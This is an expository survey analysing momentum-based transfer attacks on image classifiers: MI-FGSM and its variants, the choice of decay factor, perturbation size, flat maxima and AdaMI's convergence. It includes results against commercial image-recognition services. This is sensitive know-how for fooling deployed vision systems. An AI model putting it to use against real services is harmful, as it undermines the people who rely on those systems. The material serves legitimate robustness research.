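Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with their usual budget and ten iterations, raising the decay factor μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1. The success rate of the resulting adversarial examples on each of the other three ordinary networks rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell.

The best value of μ therefore lies between two extremes that give much weaker attacks. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and as μ grows it becomes more like FGSM.

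One reason to expect the peak near 1 is that averaging gradients cancels noise. If each gradient were a useful direction plus independent noise of equal size, equal weights would cancel the most noise. By the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ stands for the weights, ten gradients at μ = 0.9 cancel as much noise as 9.2 equally weighted ones. The figure is 7.9 at μ = 1.2 but only 3.0 at μ = 0.5 or μ = 2. The curve would therefore be fairly flat near 1, and the exact value there would hardly matter. This argument is rough, because successive gradients in a real attack are not independent and the useful direction shifts as the image changes, so the case for 1 rests mainly on experiments.

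### Why training uses smaller values

Optimisers that adjust a network's weights normally use a decay factor below 1. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) searched for good combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, and recommended momentum values between 0.80 and 0.91 for its four training set-ups.

The heavy-ball method shows why. On a simple bowl, $f(w) = hw^2/2$, its update becomes

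$$w_{k+1} = (1 + \beta - \alpha h)\, w_k - \beta\, w_{k-1}$$

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if both roots of $r^2 - (1 + \beta - \alpha h)r + \beta = 0$ are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The product of the roots is β, so they cannot both be smaller than 1 when β = 1. In the physical picture, the ball has no friction and never comes to rest. The steps can also become very large. A constant gradient of 1 adds up to 1,000 after a thousand steps, and the optimiser multiplies that sum by its learning rate.

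*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also sets out the update of Adam, a common optimiser, with momentum weights that must stay below 1. Adam keeps a moving average in which the new gradient has weight 1 − β, so at β = 1 it would ignore new gradients. For an attack with a constant β below 1, a moving average and a sum give the same moves, because the factor 1 − β doesn't change any signs.

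MI-FGSM's steps don't grow because the sign discards the size of the accumulated sum, so every step changes each pixel by α. The attack also stops after about ten steps and doesn't need to converge. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) reports that in a ten-step attack, many accumulated values lay between −0.5 and 0.5 during the first three steps, but later they tended to lie above 1 or below −1. The paper treats discarding these differences in size as a flaw of sign attacks and replaces the sign with tanh, which takes smaller steps where the accumulated value is small. With tanh, μ would affect the size of the steps as well as their direction.

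In longer attacks with fixed steps, the image can keep overshooting a maximum of the loss. Tao, Dai and colleagues found that both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM transferred worse from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 when they ran for more steps. They proved that a modified attack with shrinking steps converges, but the proof assumes a concave loss and a momentum weight that starts below 1 and decreases towards zero. The proof therefore doesn't support μ = 1, but it concerns reaching the highest loss on the surrogate, which an attack can do without transferring well.

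### Does 1 remain the best value in other attacks?

In the widest later test, Zhang and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.2 across several momentum attacks, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Most of the attacks transferred best at 1.0 or 1.2. The team varied the number of attack steps and the step size in separate tests, so these results don't show how the best μ changes with either.

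Their tuned settings for attacking Google's image-recognition service suggest that attacks with fewer steps may need a higher μ. They used μ = 1.2 with five steps for MI-FGSM, and for three of its variants they used 1.3 with four steps, 0.95 with 18, and 1.0 with 32. This pattern makes sense because μ compounds at each step. With μ = 1.2, the first gradient has about twice the weight of the last after five steps and about five times its weight after ten. But the attacks differ in other ways, and four cases are too few to establish a rule.

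Tuning raised the average success rate against Google's service by 11.6 points, from 23.6%, on 100 images. That average includes I-FGSM, which has no μ, and the tuning also changed the number of steps, so most of the gain may be unrelated to momentum.

The value 1 also works for the momentum integrated gradients attack, which at each step combines gradients from images between a black picture and the current one, and accumulates the result instead of the ordinary gradient. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report in *Defense That Attacks* that the attack's original tests found μ = 1 best, with lower success on either side. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) chooses 0.9 for the momentum inside its sampling procedure, but reports that smaller values changed transfer only slightly.

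Much longer attacks should put μ = 1 under more strain, because old gradients never fade. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, ran 250 steps, though for the opposite purpose. They altered images beyond recognition, with a perturbation size of 80, while trying to keep the network's original answer. In their white-box tests on Inception v3, they varied μ from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2:

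| μ | Sign steps | Steps along the accumulated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 51% |

A decay factor of 1 was still best after 250 steps, so the small number of steps in ordinary attacks cannot be the only reason it works. The second type of attack rescales the accumulated gradient to a fixed length, so its steps cannot grow either. Its collapse at 1.4 must therefore come from the direction of the steps, which the earliest gradients almost entirely determine at that setting. These tests provide little evidence about transfer, however, because other networks recognised fewer than 2% of the images at any μ.

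The best value also depends on what the attacker accumulates, and one method that carries gradient signs between training epochs uses μ = 0.3.

### Do targeted attacks need a shorter memory?

None of the transfer tests above varied μ in a targeted attack. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argues that momentum can hinder such attacks. In a non-targeted attack, the cross-entropy gradients start small and grow as the attack succeeds, but in a targeted attack they shrink towards zero as the surrogate's probability for the target class approaches 1.

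After normalisation, a small gradient from a late step counts as much as a large one from an early step, and errors in its direction can build up. The accumulated gradients also outweigh each new one, so successive steps become almost identical. Li and colleagues call this "noise curing". They think it helps non-targeted attacks, which only need to keep moving away from the original class, but hurts targeted ones, which need to adjust their direction as they approach a minimum.

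They did find that successive steps were very similar towards the end of a 20-step targeted attack, but they averaged this over only ten images. A plain sum would also tend to produce this pattern, because at μ = 1 the twentieth gradient has a twentieth of the total weight, whether or not the gradients have shrunk.

The shrinking itself matters less than their argument suggests. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the pixels is

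$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_t)\left(\nabla_x l_t - \sum_{j \ne t} q_j \nabla_x l_j\right), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}$$

where $l_j$ and $p_j$ are the logit and probability of class $j$, and $t$ is the desired class. The factor $1 - p_t$ is what makes the gradient vanish, and normalisation cancels it, apart from rounding errors. Without normalisation it would matter a great deal. If the gradient's length changed by a factor $r$ at each step, a gradient $k$ steps old would have $(\mu/r)^k$ times the influence of the latest one. Gradients that halved at every step would turn μ = 1 into an effective value of 2, while growing gradients would give an effective value below 1.

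Li and colleagues' remedy works in this second way. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry whose gradient grows as the output nears the desired class. They kept μ = 1 but dropped the normalisation, so recent gradients counted for somewhat more than old ones. A second loss term pushed the image away from its original class.

They tested this on six ordinary ImageNet networks, using five as surrogates and holding out the sixth, with ε = 16 and 20 steps. The baseline, a momentum attack that also randomly resizes and pads the image, had an average success rate of 29.1% on the held-out network. The new loss raised this to 35.9%, and the extra term raised it to 38.0%. These are clear gains, but the new loss also changes each gradient's direction. A direct test of the objection would have kept cross-entropy and lowered μ, whereas every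 attack in this comparison used μ = 1.

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) instead found that momentum alone made little difference to the poor transfer of targeted attacks, while random resizing and padding alone helped substantially. Combining the two with a third technique, which smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, worked best. In their view, momentum can steady an attack's direction but cannot aim it more accurately at a chosen class. They also found that targeted attacks need far more steps than the 20 or fewer that earlier researchers had usually allowed.

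They disputed the Poincaré remedy too. When the surrogates and target had diverse architectures, the loss that Li and colleagues proposed did worse than cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues blamed growing gradients for making the steps too large, although in a sign attack the gradient's size cannot change the length of a step. Their own alternative was simply to raise the desired class's logit:

$$L = -l_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial l_t} = -1$$

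This derivative stays constant no matter how confident the surrogate becomes, and the attack kept improving with more steps. It outperformed attacks using cross-entropy or the Poincaré loss.

Later researchers have mostly followed this approach and changed the loss, not μ. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reviews several such changes, including work that attributes poor transfer to the vanishing gap between the target class's logit and the others. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that an attack combining cross-entropy, momentum and input transformations stopped improving after about 20 steps. The attack kept improving, still with momentum, when it also favoured perturbations that work across different inputs.

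## Why would a steadier direction transfer better?

Momentum may move an example past errors specific to the surrogate, or it may change the image more within the same budget. It may also help for the same reasons that some training methods help a network generalise. The evidence is strongest for larger perturbations, which probably account for a good part of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM. But perturbation size cannot explain every difference between attacks, and no study appears to have isolated its effect in MI-FGSM.

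### Does momentum escape poor local maxima?

Dong and colleagues thought that momentum carries the example out of poor local maxima, where only the surrogate misclassifies it. As evidence, they attacked Inception v3 with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM and measured the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is 1 when two steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Averaged over 1,000 images, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM.

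Momentum would produce that result even if the gradients were pure noise, because successive accumulated gradients share most of their terms. Suppose every gradient were independent of the others, with normally distributed entries. The steps of I-FGSM would then have an average cosine similarity of 0. With μ = 1, the expected similarity between steps $t$ and $t+1$ of MI-FGSM would be

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}}$$

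which is 0.5 for the first two steps and 0.80 for the ninth and tenth. High similarity therefore shows that the attack moves steadily, but not that it moves anywhere useful.

A steadier direction also doesn't show that the attack escapes poor local maxima, since it can move in a straight line into one. Evidence of escape would be a path on which the surrogate's loss falls and then rises again, together with better transfer for the examples whose paths do this. Another test would start MI-FGSM from the end point of an I-FGSM run that had failed to transfer, and check whether it moves away from that point.

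Longer runs also cast doubt on the idea that I-FGSM gets stuck at a maximum. In tests by Tao and colleagues, both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM lost transfer, with I-FGSM's success rate falling from 37.1% at step 2 to 15.5% at step 20. They attribute this to the step size. On pixel $i$, a sign step equals the gradient entry $g_i$ multiplied by $\alpha/|g_i|$. This multiplier grows as the gradient shrinks near a maximum, so the attack overshoots. MI-FGSM has the same problem, with the accumulated gradient in place of $g_i$. If they are right, I-FGSM's main problem is that it cannot settle at a maximum.

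### Steady signs make a larger perturbation

Dong and colleagues also mention, in a single sentence, that steadier directions give the perturbation a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. The arithmetic is simple. If a pixel moves up in $p$ of $T$ steps and down in the rest, its final change is

$$\alpha p - \alpha(T-p) = \alpha(2p - T) = \varepsilon\left(\frac{2p}{T} - 1\right)$$

A pixel that moves up in eight of ten steps and down in the other two ends 0.6ε above its starting value, while five steps in each direction return it to that value, as in the two-pixel example.

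The same cancellation ties the size of the whole perturbation to cosine similarity. Every sign step changes each of the $N$ pixel values by α, so it has an L2 length of $\alpha\sqrt{N}$. Adding $T$ such steps gives a root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value of

$$\text{RMS} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)\bar{c}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of steps, not only successive ones. As long as no pixel hits the limits of the image range, a steadier attack in this sense is a larger attack. With ε = 16 and ten steps, the RMS change is 5.1 when $\bar{c}$ = 0, 11.9 when $\bar{c}$ = 0.5 and 16 when $\bar{c}$ = 1.

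For the pure-noise gradients above, $\bar{c}$ is 0 under I-FGSM and exactly 0.5 under MI-FGSM with μ = 1. Momentum would more than double the size of the perturbation, from 5.1 to 11.9, even though the gradients contain no useful information. Real attacks produce perturbations of similar size. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports an RMS change of about 7 for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum, both at ε = 16. The close match for momentum is partly luck, since real gradients are not pure noise and PGD's steps need not be ε/T.

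The formula also allows a second explanation of I-FGSM's decline. If signs keep flipping, increasing the number of steps T makes the perturbation smaller, because each step has size ε/T. This could lower transfer whether or not the extra steps overfit the surrogate.

This problem remains under an L2 budget, because T steps of length ε/T use the whole budget only if they all point the same way. Momentum's gain under that budget may also come partly from larger perturbations.

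### Comparisons at equal size

Chen and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They compared seven ways of updating the image, including plain gradient steps, momentum and several versions of the Adam optimiser. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, four surrogates and nine targets, and kept ε at 16 throughout.

In the first experiment, every attack stopped at the same loss on the surrogate. Momentum transferred slightly worse than plain gradient steps, and its perturbations were smaller, perhaps because it reached the required loss sooner and therefore stopped earlier. Either way, momentum had no transfer advantage when its perturbations were no longer larger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a steadier path is better in itself.

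Next they added a term to the loss that rewarded distance from the original image, again stopping at a fixed cross-entropy. Transfer rose in every case. Finally, they tuned each attack to stop at an RMS change of 15, and almost all of the seven attacks then transferred about equally well from any given surrogate.

That last result is striking, but an RMS change of 15 is very close to the maximum of 16. The average squared change is then 88% of its maximum, so most pixels must be at or near the edge of the budget. PGD normally reaches only 7 and its momentum version 12, and differences that matter at those sizes might disappear near the maximum. The printed update in Chen and colleagues' paper also uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the result may not fully apply to MI-FGSM.

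*Transfer Attacks Revisited* looked at size on commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. Across its attacks, none of which used momentum, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found a correlation above 0.8 between misclassification and L2 norm, against at most 0.41 for the L-infinity norm. Its researchers then dropped gradients altogether. They shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled a surrogate. These patterns fooled the services on 16.5% to 39.1% of images, more than many of the gradient attacks managed. (A shift of 0.1 is about 25 on the 0–255 scale, well above the usual 16.)

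So large perturbations transfer to some extent whatever their direction, but direction matters too, as FGSM shows most clearly. It moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, so no attack within the budget can be much larger, yet MI-FGSM transferred better from every surrogate. The same was true under the L2 norm, where the one-step attack used the entire budget and reached 41.0% from Inception v3 to Inception v4, compared with 67.6% for momentum, whose perturbations could not be longer. These figures don't show how much of the gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM is due to size, since I-FGSM has a better direction than FGSM but a smaller perturbation.

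Recent work on visible distortion also suggests that perturbation size doesn't fully explain transfer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that, at a fixed ε of 16, almost all of 23 transfer attacks altered images more visibly than PGD. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead varied ε from 2 to 32 in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks then scored better on almost every measure of image quality, because they needed a smaller budget to reach the same success rate.

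The attacks in that comparison change much more than the momentum term, and its success rates include the surrogate. A modified MI-FGSM that penalises the largest pixel changes gives better evidence about momentum. Dai and colleagues report that it kept a competitive success rate while improving all their quality scores, one of which depends only on the RMS change. Some of the extra perturbation size that momentum adds is apparently unnecessary.

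### Is making an example like training a model?

Dong and colleagues' third explanation is an analogy with model training. They argue that because momentum and extra data usually help a model generalise, momentum and extra surrogates should help an adversarial example transfer. This restates the results more than it explains them, but it leads to predictions that could prove false.

If momentum protects against overfitting to the surrogate, it should matter less with more surrogates, just as other protections against overfitting matter less with more data. Dong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Momentum raised success rates by 16 to 26 points with three surrogates, and by 28 to 39 points with the best single one. However, success rates were already higher with three surrogates, which left less room for improvement.

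I-FGSM often transfers best after very few steps, so early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting, can help, but it doesn't close the gap with momentum. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, ran PGD and a momentum attack for 100 steps and compared the best perturbation each produced along the way. With ResNet-34 as the source model, the momentum attack still did better by 8 to 17 points on seven target models. Running for too long therefore doesn't fully explain why the plain attack transfers worse, although this test did not equalise perturbation size.

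Wang and colleagues proposed a more exact meaning for overfitting, based on the interaction between two altered pixels. It is the extra effect of changing both together, beyond the sum of what each contributes without the other. If the attack's effect is roughly quadratic in the perturbation δ, the interaction between pixels $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij} \approx \delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ measures how changing one pixel alters the gradient on the other. A perturbation with large positive interactions relies on many pixels working together in a way that suits the surrogate, and another network may not respond to the same combination.

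To test this, they generated perturbations under different penalties and stopped them all at the same L2 norm. The perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better between ResNets and DenseNets. This is good evidence that perturbations of the same size can differ in how well they transfer.

The evidence for a link to momentum is weaker. Interactions grow with the square of the perturbation's size, so Wang and colleagues thought it unfair to compare the ordinary momentum attack directly with PGD. Instead, they proved that momentum reduces interactions in most cases for a revised attack, which steps along a plain average of past gradients with no sign function. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends this line of proof to twelve methods, including momentum. Neither result measures how much of MI-FGSM's gain comes from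 weaker interactions.

### Flat maxima

Another prediction of the training analogy concerns flatness. Many researchers have found that networks generalise better when small changes to their weights barely raise the loss. The equivalent for an attack is an example whose neighbours also have a high loss. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, a broad maximum on one is likely to stay high on the other, while a narrow peak may not. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) writes the objective of one such attack as

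$$\max_{x^* \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \; \min_{x' \in B_\xi(x^*)} J(x', y)$$

The attacker looks for an image $x^*$ within the budget that makes the lowest loss within a smaller distance ξ of $x^*$ as high as possible.

Seeking flatness does help transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) added a penalty on the gradients at nearby points, which improved transfer from Inception v3 for both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. Momentum alone evidently does not achieve all the flatness that helps. Determining whether it achieves any would require measuring flatness around the examples that each attack produces.

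The largest recent comparison, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), gives encouraging but mixed evidence that flat maxima transfer better. Two attacks that seek flat maxima averaged success rates of 70.6% and 77.5%, against 38.3% for MI-FGSM. But an attack designed to find flat maxima that lie close together on four surrogates averaged 59.7%, below the 66.8% from simply combining the same surrogates. Perturbation size is a possible confounder here too, because Dai and colleagues show that the 77.5% attack produces visible artefacts from pixels at the limit of the budget.

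Gradient history and flatness may also be useful together. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) argues that flatness around a single point is too local a guide, and uses the accumulated gradient to help choose the direction in which to search for low-loss neighbours.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test directly whether perturbation size explains momentum's advantage, an experimenter could run I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on the same images, surrogate and budget, then compare their success rates at several equal RMS sizes well below the ceiling, say 4, 6, 8 and 10 for ε = 16. If size is the explanation, the two attacks should have the same success rate at each RMS value. To match sizes, the experimenter could shrink a finished perturbation by a constant factor, which keeps it within the budget and preserves its direction, or enlarge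 I-FGSM's perturbations by taking bigger steps and clipping them. It would be even less work to take an existing test of different budgets and plot success against RMS change instead of ε.

A second check would be to combine the signs of MI-FGSM's finished perturbation with the magnitudes of I-FGSM's, pixel by pixel, and vice versa. Pixels that I-FGSM left unchanged have no sign, so they would need one from its last gradient. The result would support size as the explanation if success depended on which method supplied the magnitudes, and direction if it depended on which supplied the signs.

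If MI-FGSM still transferred better at equal size, the next measurement would be how closely its accumulated gradient aligns with the target's gradient. For a small step $s$, the target's loss changes by about $\nabla_x J_{\text{target}} \cdot s$. Each surrogate gradient plausibly has a part that other networks share and a part specific to the surrogate. If the surrogate-specific part varies more from step to step, adding up gradients will cancel more of it, and the accumulated gradient should point closer to the target's gradient than the latest one does. Experimenters can check this at every step because, unlike real black-box attackers, they have access to the target's gradients.

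## How have later attacks changed what is accumulated?

Most later momentum attacks keep MI-FGSM's running sum and sign step but change which gradients are summed. NI-FGSM computes each gradient at a point ahead of the current image, EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM use gradients from neighbouring images, and global momentum initialisation initialises the sum before the attack starts. AdaMI, from December 2025, keeps the sum but replaces the sign with a separate scale for each pixel. So far, using neighbouring images has raised transfer much more than replacing the sign has, but it takes ten to twenty times as many gradients.

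### Looking ahead

Nesterov momentum is a variant of the heavy-ball method. Part of each heavy-ball step comes from the accumulated gradient and is known before the optimiser computes the new gradient. Nesterov's method makes that part of the move first and computes the gradient where it lands, so the new gradient can correct the accumulated direction one step earlier. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM:

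$$x_t^{nes} = x_t^* + \alpha \mu g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes}, y)\|_1}$$

The attacker uses $x_t^{nes}$ only to compute the gradient, then takes the usual sign step from $x_t^*$. This requires no extra gradient computations. Lin and colleagues hoped this change would help the attack leave poor local maxima sooner. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, they found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at equal step counts from 4 to 16.

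Taken literally, the formula gives almost no look-ahead. Inception v3 takes 268,203 pixel values, and each normalised gradient has an L1 norm of 1, so after ten steps the entries of $g_t$ have an average magnitude of at most 0.00004. Multiplying by a step size of 1.6 shifts pixel values by less than a ten-thousandth of a grey level on average. The published gains suggest that the researchers' code scales the gradient differently, perhaps dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the sum of absolute values. This difference in scaling would not change the steps MI-FGSM takes.

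With that scaling, the look-ahead can instead reach too far. The sum keeps growing when μ = 1, so late in the attack the look-ahead point can lie many step sizes from the image, although each step moves the image by only α. In ordinary Nesterov momentum, the two distances match.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, also doubted that the accumulated gradient was the best direction for looking ahead, since it contains so much old information, so they looked ahead along the previous step's gradient alone. Examples made this way on Inception v3 had a 60.2% success rate against Inception v4, compared with 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM. Against the three networks from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, NI-FGSM did no better than MI-FGSM, and the new version gained at most 1.5 points.

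### Averaging over neighbouring images

The same team's main proposal, EMI-FGSM, looks at several points along that line and averages their gradients:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^* + c_i\, \bar g_{t-1},\, y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\bar g_t}{\|\bar g_t\|_1}$$

The experiments used $N = 11$ points, with the coefficients $c_i$ evenly spaced from −7 to 7, so the points lie both ahead of and behind the current image. The success rate of adversarial examples made on Inception v3 and tested against Inception v4 rose to 72.7%.

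Two variants averaged gradients in the same way but at different points. Placing the points along the accumulated gradient made transfer considerably lower. Scattering them at random around the image also made transfer considerably lower on ordinary networks, though slightly higher on adversarially trained ones. The gain therefore depends on where the attacker computes the gradients as well as on how many are computed.

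Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, did use random neighbours, but as a correction to the current gradient. They define the "gradient variance" at an image as

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

where each $r_i$ shifts every pixel by a random amount of up to 1.5ε. Despite its name, this is not a variance in the statistical sense. It is the difference between the average gradient nearby and the gradient at the image itself. VMI-FGSM adds the value from the previous step to the current gradient before normalising:

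$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + V(x_{t-1}^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + V(x_{t-1}^*)\|_1}$$

Written out, the corrected gradient is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}^* + r_i, y)}_{\text{average around the last image}} + \underbrace{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) - \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}^*, y)}_{\text{change since then}}$$

Variance-reduction methods in training have the same structure. They take a reliable average computed earlier and update it with the change in a noisier gradient that takes less computation. Wang and He cite these methods as their inspiration, although they were designed to speed up convergence rather than improve generalisation.

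With 20 neighbours per step, VMI-FGSM raised the success rate of examples crafted on Inception v3 against Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%. It also helped against the networks from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, raising success on one version of Inception v3 from 13.1% to 32.8%. Even a neighbourhood of 0.2ε gave a clear improvement. Success against ordinary networks was highest at 1.5ε, while success against the adversarially trained ones was still rising at that size.

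The flatness argument offers one reason why neighbours help. The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so an attacker who follows it climbs a smoothed loss surface, on which narrow peaks specific to the surrogate are lower. EMI-FGSM smooths along a single line, and VMI-FGSM smooths in all directions. Neither team measured how flat the resulting maxima were.

### Building up momentum before the attack

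In MI-FGSM, the first step relies on one gradient and the second on two. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, argue that these early steps are poorly aimed. They first run five preliminary steps of MI-FGSM with ten times the usual step size, then restore the clean image and keep only the accumulated gradient. The actual attack starts from that sum instead of from zero.

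The preliminary steps are ten times the normal size and are meant to collect gradients from all over the permitted region. In a ten-step attack with α = ε/T, a step of that size equals ε, the largest perturbation allowed, so the first preliminary step is the same as FGSM. With μ = 1, the preliminary steps supply five of the six gradients accumulated at the first real step and a third of those accumulated by the last.

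When adversarial examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, the method raised their success rate from 44.4% to 54.1% with only 50% more gradient computations. It made almost no difference against the adversarially trained networks, where the success rate of these examples changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points.

The evidence for the proposed reason is weaker. The team compared accumulated gradients two steps apart and found that the cosine similarity between the first and third was nearly 0.3 lower than between the eighth and tenth. With preliminary steps, the gap was below 0.1. But they also found almost no similarity between the individual gradients, which would produce both results. If the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between the sums of the first $s$ and first $t$ gradients is $\sqrt{s/t}$ for $s < t$. The predicted gap is then $\sqrt{8/10}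 - \sqrt{1/3} = 0.32$ without preliminary steps and $\sqrt{13/15} - \sqrt{6/8} = 0.06$ with them. The measurements would look the same if the preliminary gradients contained nothing useful, so the support for the method comes from its success rates.

Zhang and colleagues found in their tests that this initialisation clearly helped only a few attacks and did not improve NI-FGSM, although the original experiments had shown gains for it too. They replaced the five preliminary steps with gradients from five random images within the budget. This improved every attack they tried, and by more than the original initialisation did. If these results hold, sampling the region around the image matters more than following a path through it.

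Attackers can combine all these changes with input transformations by computing the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image. When Wang and He added three such transformations to both attacks, the advantage of VMI-FGSM over MI-FGSM shrank from 28 points to 3 on Inception v4, where the gains overlapped, but grew from 11 points to about 20 on the most resistant adversarially trained network.

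### Why sign steps need not converge

Tao and colleagues proposed AdaMI to address a different problem. They argue that a sign attack with a fixed step size may not reach the maximum of the loss, even when the loss is concave and has only one maximum.

A single pixel is enough to show this. Let δ be the change to the pixel, and suppose the loss is

$$J(\delta) = -(\delta - 2.5)^2$$

which is highest at δ = 2.5. With a step size of 1, I-FGSM moves the pixel from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The derivative is now negative, so the pixel goes back to 2, then up to 3 again, and so on for ever. Ordinary gradient ascent with a step size of 0.25 would halve the distance to 2.5 at every step, because the derivative shrinks near the maximum. The sign discards exactly that information.

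MI-FGSM with μ = 1 does worse here. By the time the pixel passes 2.5, the accumulated gradient has grown to 3, and it takes three negative gradients to cancel it. The pixel oscillates like the ball without friction. It moves through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, stops for a step, and then returns to 0, where the cycle starts again. Smaller steps would bring I-FGSM closer to the maximum, but MI-FGSM would still swing across the same range.

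Shrinking the steps over time cures I-FGSM in this example, though not in general. Let $a$ and $b$ be the distances of two pixels from their best values, and let the loss be

$$J(a, b) = -|a - b| - \tfrac{1}{2}|a + b|$$

This function is also concave, with its maximum at $a = b = 0$. Suppose $a + b$ is positive. The gradient is (−1.5, 0.5) when $a > b$ and (0.5, −1.5) when $a < b$, so the sign step is (−α, +α) or (+α, −α), and neither changes $a + b$. Unless $a$ and $b$ become exactly equal, I-FGSM never gets closer to $a + b = 0$, whatever its step sizes. The two gradients add up to (−1, −1), so an attack that adds gradients before taking the sign can reduce $a + b$. An attack that keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components can also reduce it.

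Tao and colleagues cite published counterexamples of this kind. They acknowledge that sign methods can converge under stronger assumptions, such as smoothness, which the two-pixel loss lacks.

### How AdaMI replaces the sign

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already tried dropping the sign in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*. They adapted Adam, which divides the accumulated gradient on each pixel by the typical size of that pixel's past gradients. They pointed out that taking the sign afterwards would undo this change, since dividing a number by a positive one doesn't change its sign. Their attack therefore scales the whole step to a set length and clips the result to the budget. With their settings, the last of ten steps is about a third as long as the first. The attack raised the success rate of adversarial examples made on Inception v3 and tested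 on Inception v4 from 54.3% to 60.7%.

AdaMI instead divides by the typical size of the past accumulated gradients. The sum itself is the same as in MI-FGSM, apart from a decay factor $\mu_t$ that falls over time. For each pixel $i$, the attacker then keeps a moving average of its square and uses it to scale the step:

$$v_{t+1,i} = \rho\, v_{t,i} + (1-\rho)\, g_{t+1,i}^2, \qquad x_{t+1,i}^* = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x_{t,i}^* + \alpha_t \frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i}}}\right)$$

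A tiny constant added to $v$ prevents division by zero. The step size is $\alpha_t = \alpha/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ starts at 1. The parameter ρ sets how far back the average reaches. If ρ = 0, then $v$ is the latest square, the fraction equals the sign of $g$, and AdaMI differs from MI-FGSM only in its shrinking steps and falling decay factor. With a larger ρ, a pixel moves less when its accumulated gradient is small compared with its own past values.

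In the earlier two-pixel example, the accumulated gradient over four steps was 0.6, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 on the first pixel and 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.8 on the second. MI-FGSM changed both pixels by ε. With ρ = 0.5, μ = 1 and α = ε/4, AdaMI would change the first by 0.70ε and the second by 0.93ε. The first pixel would change less because its gradients disagree in sign. Most of the reduction would come at the second step, when its accumulated gradient drops to 0.1.

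### What the convergence theorem covers

Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges if the loss $J$ is concave, its gradients are bounded, and the decay factor shrinks as $\mu_t = \mu\lambda^{t-1}$ with $0 < \lambda < 1$. Let $x^{opt}$ be the best image within the budget and $\bar x_T$ the average of the images from all $T$ steps. Then

$$J(x^{opt}) - J(\bar x_T) \le O\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|g_{1:T,i}\|\right)$$

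where $g_{1:T,i}$ lists the accumulated gradients on pixel $i$ over the attack. Under these assumptions each entry is bounded, so the length of the list grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ and the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. That is the best possible rate for general concave problems.

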